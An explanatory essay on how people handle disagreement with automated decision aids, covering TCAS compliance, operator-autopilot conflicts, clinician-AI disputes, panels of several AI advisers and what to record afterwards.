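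The eight-second test is harsh, because a pilot who reacts in five seconds and then accelerates at the expected rate needs just over eight seconds to go from level flight to the usual 1,500 feet a minute. An aircraft that is climbing when it gets a TCAS instruction to descend needs longer. But slow reactions don't explain all the failures. Even with what the analysis called a generous margin, about half the pilots told to climb or descend didn't reach the required rate, and the rate of opposite reactions was as high as 22%.

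Pilots' own reports are more favourable. *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, run by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA. Pilots reported not following 15% of instructions and responding in the opposite direction to 6%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since a pilot who climbs too slowly may well report having obeyed.

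The most common reason pilots didn't follow an instruction, in 45% of those cases, was that they had the other aircraft in sight. A pilot can watch the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and can't see what its crew is about to do, even when the pilot appears to have evidence the aid lacks. In the radar data, following the instructions increased the vertical distance between aircraft, while failing to follow them correctly reduced it. The radar study didn't investigate why pilots failed to comply.

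*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), recommends recurrent training. Airbus promotes an autopilot and flight-display function that helps crews fly TCAS instructions accurately.

### Accepting urgent advice without checking it

The TCAS rule is designed to have pilots act on the advice before they have checked it. Operators may respond to other aids in the same way, even if no one intended them to. Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts when they were short of time, and Westin's air traffic controllers accepted more suggestions when they were busy. These results fit the explanation that participants stopped checking, but don't prove it.

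An operator who accepts every recommendation is only as accurate as the aid. If operators will have no time to check an aid's advice, designers should therefore hold the aid to the standard they would set for a system that acts by itself. Having the operator sign off on each action provides someone to blame but adds little protection. Operators may help more by preparing for urgent decisions in advance, for instance by checking during a quiet hour that the aid has the current maintenance list.

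### When operator and automation act against each other

A machine may carry out its plan even after the operator rejects it. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, define a conflict as two actions that push a system towards different states. This can happen even when the operator and the automation share a goal. If both are aiming for an altitude of 5,000 feet, but one has the aircraft's present altitude as 4,000 feet and the other as 6,000, one will try to climb and the other to descend. Conflicts can also arise from contradictory goals, or from competition for a limited resource such as engine thrust.

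These actions can cancel each other out and also hide the evidence. At the tank, an operator who suspects a leak might start draining the water to a safe place while the automatic level control opens the make-up valve. The level would hardly change, and anyone checking it later might conclude that nothing was wrong.

In one real case that Pizziol and colleagues analyse, a pilot set a target altitude and the autopilot prepared to level off there. As the aircraft approached the target, the autopilot switched to its levelling mode. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, not realising that this cancelled the levelling mode, and the aircraft climbed through the target altitude. Each action was permitted and made sense on its own.

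The other case involved an unmanned helicopter in July 2011. It was flying to its first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took manual control. While bringing it in to land, he happened to fly over that waypoint, and the software recorded the first stage of the mission as complete. When the rain stopped, he switched the automatic plan back on and the helicopter headed for the second waypoint. The team had expected it to resume the first stage, and began to panic. About a dozen other people were monitoring the mission or doing related work, and nobody understood what the helicopter was doing.

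Pizziol and colleagues modelled both cases as Petri nets, which are diagrams of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. In each model, one party reached a state from which an expected step could no longer happen. A designer can search for such states in the model before anyone flies the aircraft.

They propose that the system either allow a change only when both parties take part in it or inform one party of the other's change. Informing is less certain to work when the recipient is a person, who may miss or misread the message. An override should therefore stop the aid's present action and also tell the aid what the operator is now controlling. Before handing control back, the operator should check what the aid will do next.

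### Clinicians and AI: defer, overrule or ask a colleague

Doctors often have more time than pilots, and they usually have no fixed rule about whose view prevails. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three proposals for handling a disagreement and applies each to the imaginary case of a 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung, but the patient has a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs.

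One proposal is to defer to the AI. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that, on the evidence alone, a doctor should adopt the judgement of an AI that is the better judge. Grote and Berens think deferring is reasonable because such a system has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that a treatment decision involves more than accuracy. The doctor can also see how ill the patient looks and hear that they are worried about bleeding. The doctor's access to this extra information seems to be the better objection, because it would still apply if the AI were far more accurate than the doctor on the information it has.

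A second proposal gives the doctor power to overrule the AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and World Health Organization guidance asks for something similar. Neither specifies when to use that power. Pozzi and colleagues give the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England as an example of a harmful override. It seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI, so it is hard to know how common these are.

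The third proposal is Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", which requires a second physician's opinion whenever an AI contradicts the first physician's diagnosis. Two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility as a physician and an AI can't. However, a lung clot may need prompt treatment, and the second physician might recommend a third option. Like the tiebreakers in Berger's simulation, the second physician may also pick the right side no more often than a policy of always following the AI would.

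Under the rule, nobody examines the cases where the doctor and the AI agree, either. If the doctor is right 60% of the time and the AI 70% on a two-answer question, and their errors are independent, they agree in 54% of cases and are both wrong in 12%, so about 22% of their agreements are wrong. With the error correlation of .41 that Shi and colleagues measured, the share rises to 29%. Pozzi and colleagues cite the term "false confirmation" for cases where the AI's agreement strengthens a doctor's mistaken belief.

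They answer that the right course depends on the kind of disagreement and the AI's assigned role. If the AI has only the scan, the doctor can weigh its recommendation against what else is known about the patient. If both have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently, the patient's own priorities matter. In the example, both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. The doctor should also tell the patient about the clot, since the doctor and the AI agree that it exists. Other options include repeating a test, pausing treatment, changing a dose or referring the patient to a specialist.

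In the example, the doctor might compromise on a short course of blood thinners. This is reasonable if the evidence supports it, but a compromise isn't safer merely because it lies between two recommendations. A reduced dose, for instance, could cause bleeding and still fail to control the clot. The doctor has to compare the consequences of the compromise with those of the other options, as in the tank example.

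Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover all disagreements. This is persuasive for treatment decisions when there is time to deliberate. But case-by-case judgement can fail when people have seconds to act and can't see each other's decisions, as Überlingen shows. A hospital could reasonably set fixed responses for a few emergencies and leave other disagreements to judgement.

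### Adding more AI advisers

An operator can also ask several AIs, which is faster than finding a colleague. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people. Each made 50 predictions about a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. People first answered alone and were right about 64% of the time. They then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right 70% of the time.

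Final answers were better with three AIs than with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but the reoffending task showed no significant improvement. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one in any task. In another version with three AIs, adding human faces, names and a conversational tone didn't change accuracy.

Agreement among the AIs strongly affected how people responded. The table covers cases in the three-AI groups where the person's first answer differed from the answer most of the AIs gave.

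| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous, split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous, split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%, 46% | 21%, 60% |
| Reoffending | 54%, 31% | 42%, 75% |
| Dating | 59%, 37% | 32%, 65% |

Unanimous advice persuaded more people, whether it was right or wrong. Some participants said they followed the majority because it seemed more likely to be correct, while others felt pressure to go along. A single dissenter among five AIs made people less likely to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks. But the AIs weren't randomly assigned to agree or disagree, so the unanimous cases may also have been easier or different in other ways.

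When the five AIs split three to two, seeing their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but such a panel also has little to offer. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

(p / (1 − p))ᵐ

where p is each adviser's accuracy and m is the majority's lead in votes. With p at 70%, a three-to-two majority is right 70% of the time, exactly like a single adviser. A four-to-one majority is right 93% of the time.

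*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that splits are normal even in an ideal panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Close votes are less reliable. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 94% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of eight-to-six votes.

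AIs often share training data and make the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent advisers. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree. If a shared fault makes all three wrong in 10% of cases, while each is still right 70% of the time overall, they are right only 79% of the time when they all agree. Advisers that disagree less often than independent ones would may share errors, after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy.

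If three AIs at the tank all rely on the level sensor, giving one of them the maintenance log or sending someone to look at the floor would probably help more than adding a fourth.

### What to record

The BFU could reconstruct the Überlingen collision to the second because recorders had preserved the flight data, cockpit conversations, TCAS instructions and radio messages. Few disputes with a decision aid leave such a complete record, so the operator and the aid's designers have to decide what to keep.

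| Record | Example at the tank | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Both first recommendations, with times | 10:42, operator "shut down", aid "run on" | Whether either changed after seeing the other |
| The inputs each had | Operator saw water; aid assumed a dry floor | Whether information was missing |
| The point of divergence | Diagnosis | Which part of the reasoning to examine |
| The options and the time available | Technician 20 minutes away, decision due in five | Whether a safer choice was possible |
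| Who had authority, and under what rule | Shift supervisor, under the low-level rule | Who answers for the decision |
| The action and the reason given then | Shutdown because of water on the floor | Whether the reason was sound |
| What people found later | Leak at a pipe joint | Which diagnosis was right |

The record should also include the version of the aid, since an update may change its advice. If several AIs gave advice, the record should include each one's vote as well as the majority's answer. Sasahara and colleagues recommend recording the votes and keeping a minority warning of serious danger visible to the user, even when the system presents a single combined answer.

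Reviewers should judge the decision first by what people knew and could do at the time. An operator who shut down because of a 40% chance of a serious leak may have decided well even if the sensor turns out to have been faulty. To limit hindsight bias, one reviewer could assess the decision before learning the outcome. Responsibility may also lie with people who weren't in the room, such as the managers in Zurich who accepted single-person night shifts.

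An override by itself is poor evidence that the aid was wrong, so designers shouldn't use it as a correction until someone has established the true cause. What to fix then depends on where the operator and the aid diverged. If the aid lacked an observation, it may need a new input. If it made a wrong diagnosis, it may need better training data, and if the dispute was about goals, management may need to decide. After a shutdown, a technician can usually find out whether the tank was leaking, but in medicine no one learns how the patient would have done under the rejected treatment, so reviewers may have to compare many similar cases.

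The records also need to cover accepted advice, which the reviews of drug alerts left out. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, IATA asks airlines to use recorded flight data to monitor how pilots respond to collision-avoidance instructions, and to correct shortcomings through training. These instructions are rare enough for an airline to check them all. A hospital or plant with thousands of recommendations a day could check a random sample of those its staff accepted, along with the overrides.
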